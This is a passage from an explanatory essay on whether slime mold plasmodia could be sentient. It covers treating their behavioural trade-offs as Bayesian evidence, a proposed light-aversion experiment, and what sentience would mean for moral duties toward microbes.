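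This defence is reasonable if it only means that we know how to interpret the marker in animals with brains. It is weaker if it means that an organism without neurons cannot be sentient, because Reber disputes that very claim. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, an ethics paper, describes cellular consciousness as highly speculative, but still calls the reply "because it does not involve a neuron" not entirely convincing.

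The remaining option is to count the slime mold's trade-offs as some evidence of sentience. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of sentient organisms make such trade-offs and 60 per cent of non-sentient ones do. Seeing a trade-off then multiplies the odds of sentience by 90/60, or 1.5. Someone who began by giving the crab a 20 per cent chance of being sentient should raise it to about 27 per cent. Someone who gave the slime mold a chance of 1 in 1,000 should raise it to about 1.5 in 1,000. The evidence has the same weight in both cases, but the slime mold remains very unlikely to be sentient because its initial probability was so much lower.

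This seems the fairest treatment. But if experiments showed that softening and tightening of the wall fully explain the trade-off, it would no longer be evidence of sentience, because we would expect to see it whether or not the plasmodium was sentient. The starting probabilities are also open to dispute. Reber would start near 100 per cent for both organisms, and no experiment on trade-offs would do much to settle his disagreement with someone who started near zero.

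A version of the second crab experiment would be more informative. Researchers could let plasmodia feed in the dark, briefly shine light on them, wait until their contractions returned to normal, and then offer a second food, also in the dark. To control for damage, other plasmodia would get the same dose of light before they reached the first food. If only the plasmodia that were exposed to light while feeding were quicker to abandon the first food, they would have connected that food with something harmful that was no longer present. This result would be much harder to explain as two immediate forces acting on the same wall, though it would not prove that the light had felt bad.

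### What would follow for moral status

Birch argues that people have a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, meaning suffering that serves no defensible purpose or that reasonable precautions would have prevented. If the slime mold is not sentient, this duty does not apply to it, and cutting up a plasmodium for an experiment does it no wrong. People could still have other reasons to protect slime molds, such as their role in a forest ecosystem.

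Tomasik (2017), in *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms*, points out that microbes, rather than animals, account for most of the metabolism of organisms that feed on organic matter. If Reber is right, cooking, washing and taking antibiotics all kill sentient beings in huge numbers, and it would be hard to know how to help them because nobody knows what a good life for a bacterium would be.

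If integrated information theory or panpsychism is right, the slime mold might have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It would then be conscious but not sentient, and could not suffer. Even if it were sentient, some philosophers might not think its suffering matters morally. Peter Carruthers once wrote that invertebrates have minds but that it is not wrong to ignore their suffering, a view that Birch quotes and strongly disagrees with.

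If the slime mold has only a small chance of being conscious, the practical consequences are probably small too. Birch's framework would not require any precautions, because we lack the evidence to identify what harms a plasmodium's welfare. A cautious researcher might still avoid exposing plasmodia to bright light or strong salt needlessly, since this takes almost no effort. It would be harder to decide how much a larger experiment matters, because one plasmodium can be cut into ten, and ten can fuse back into one.
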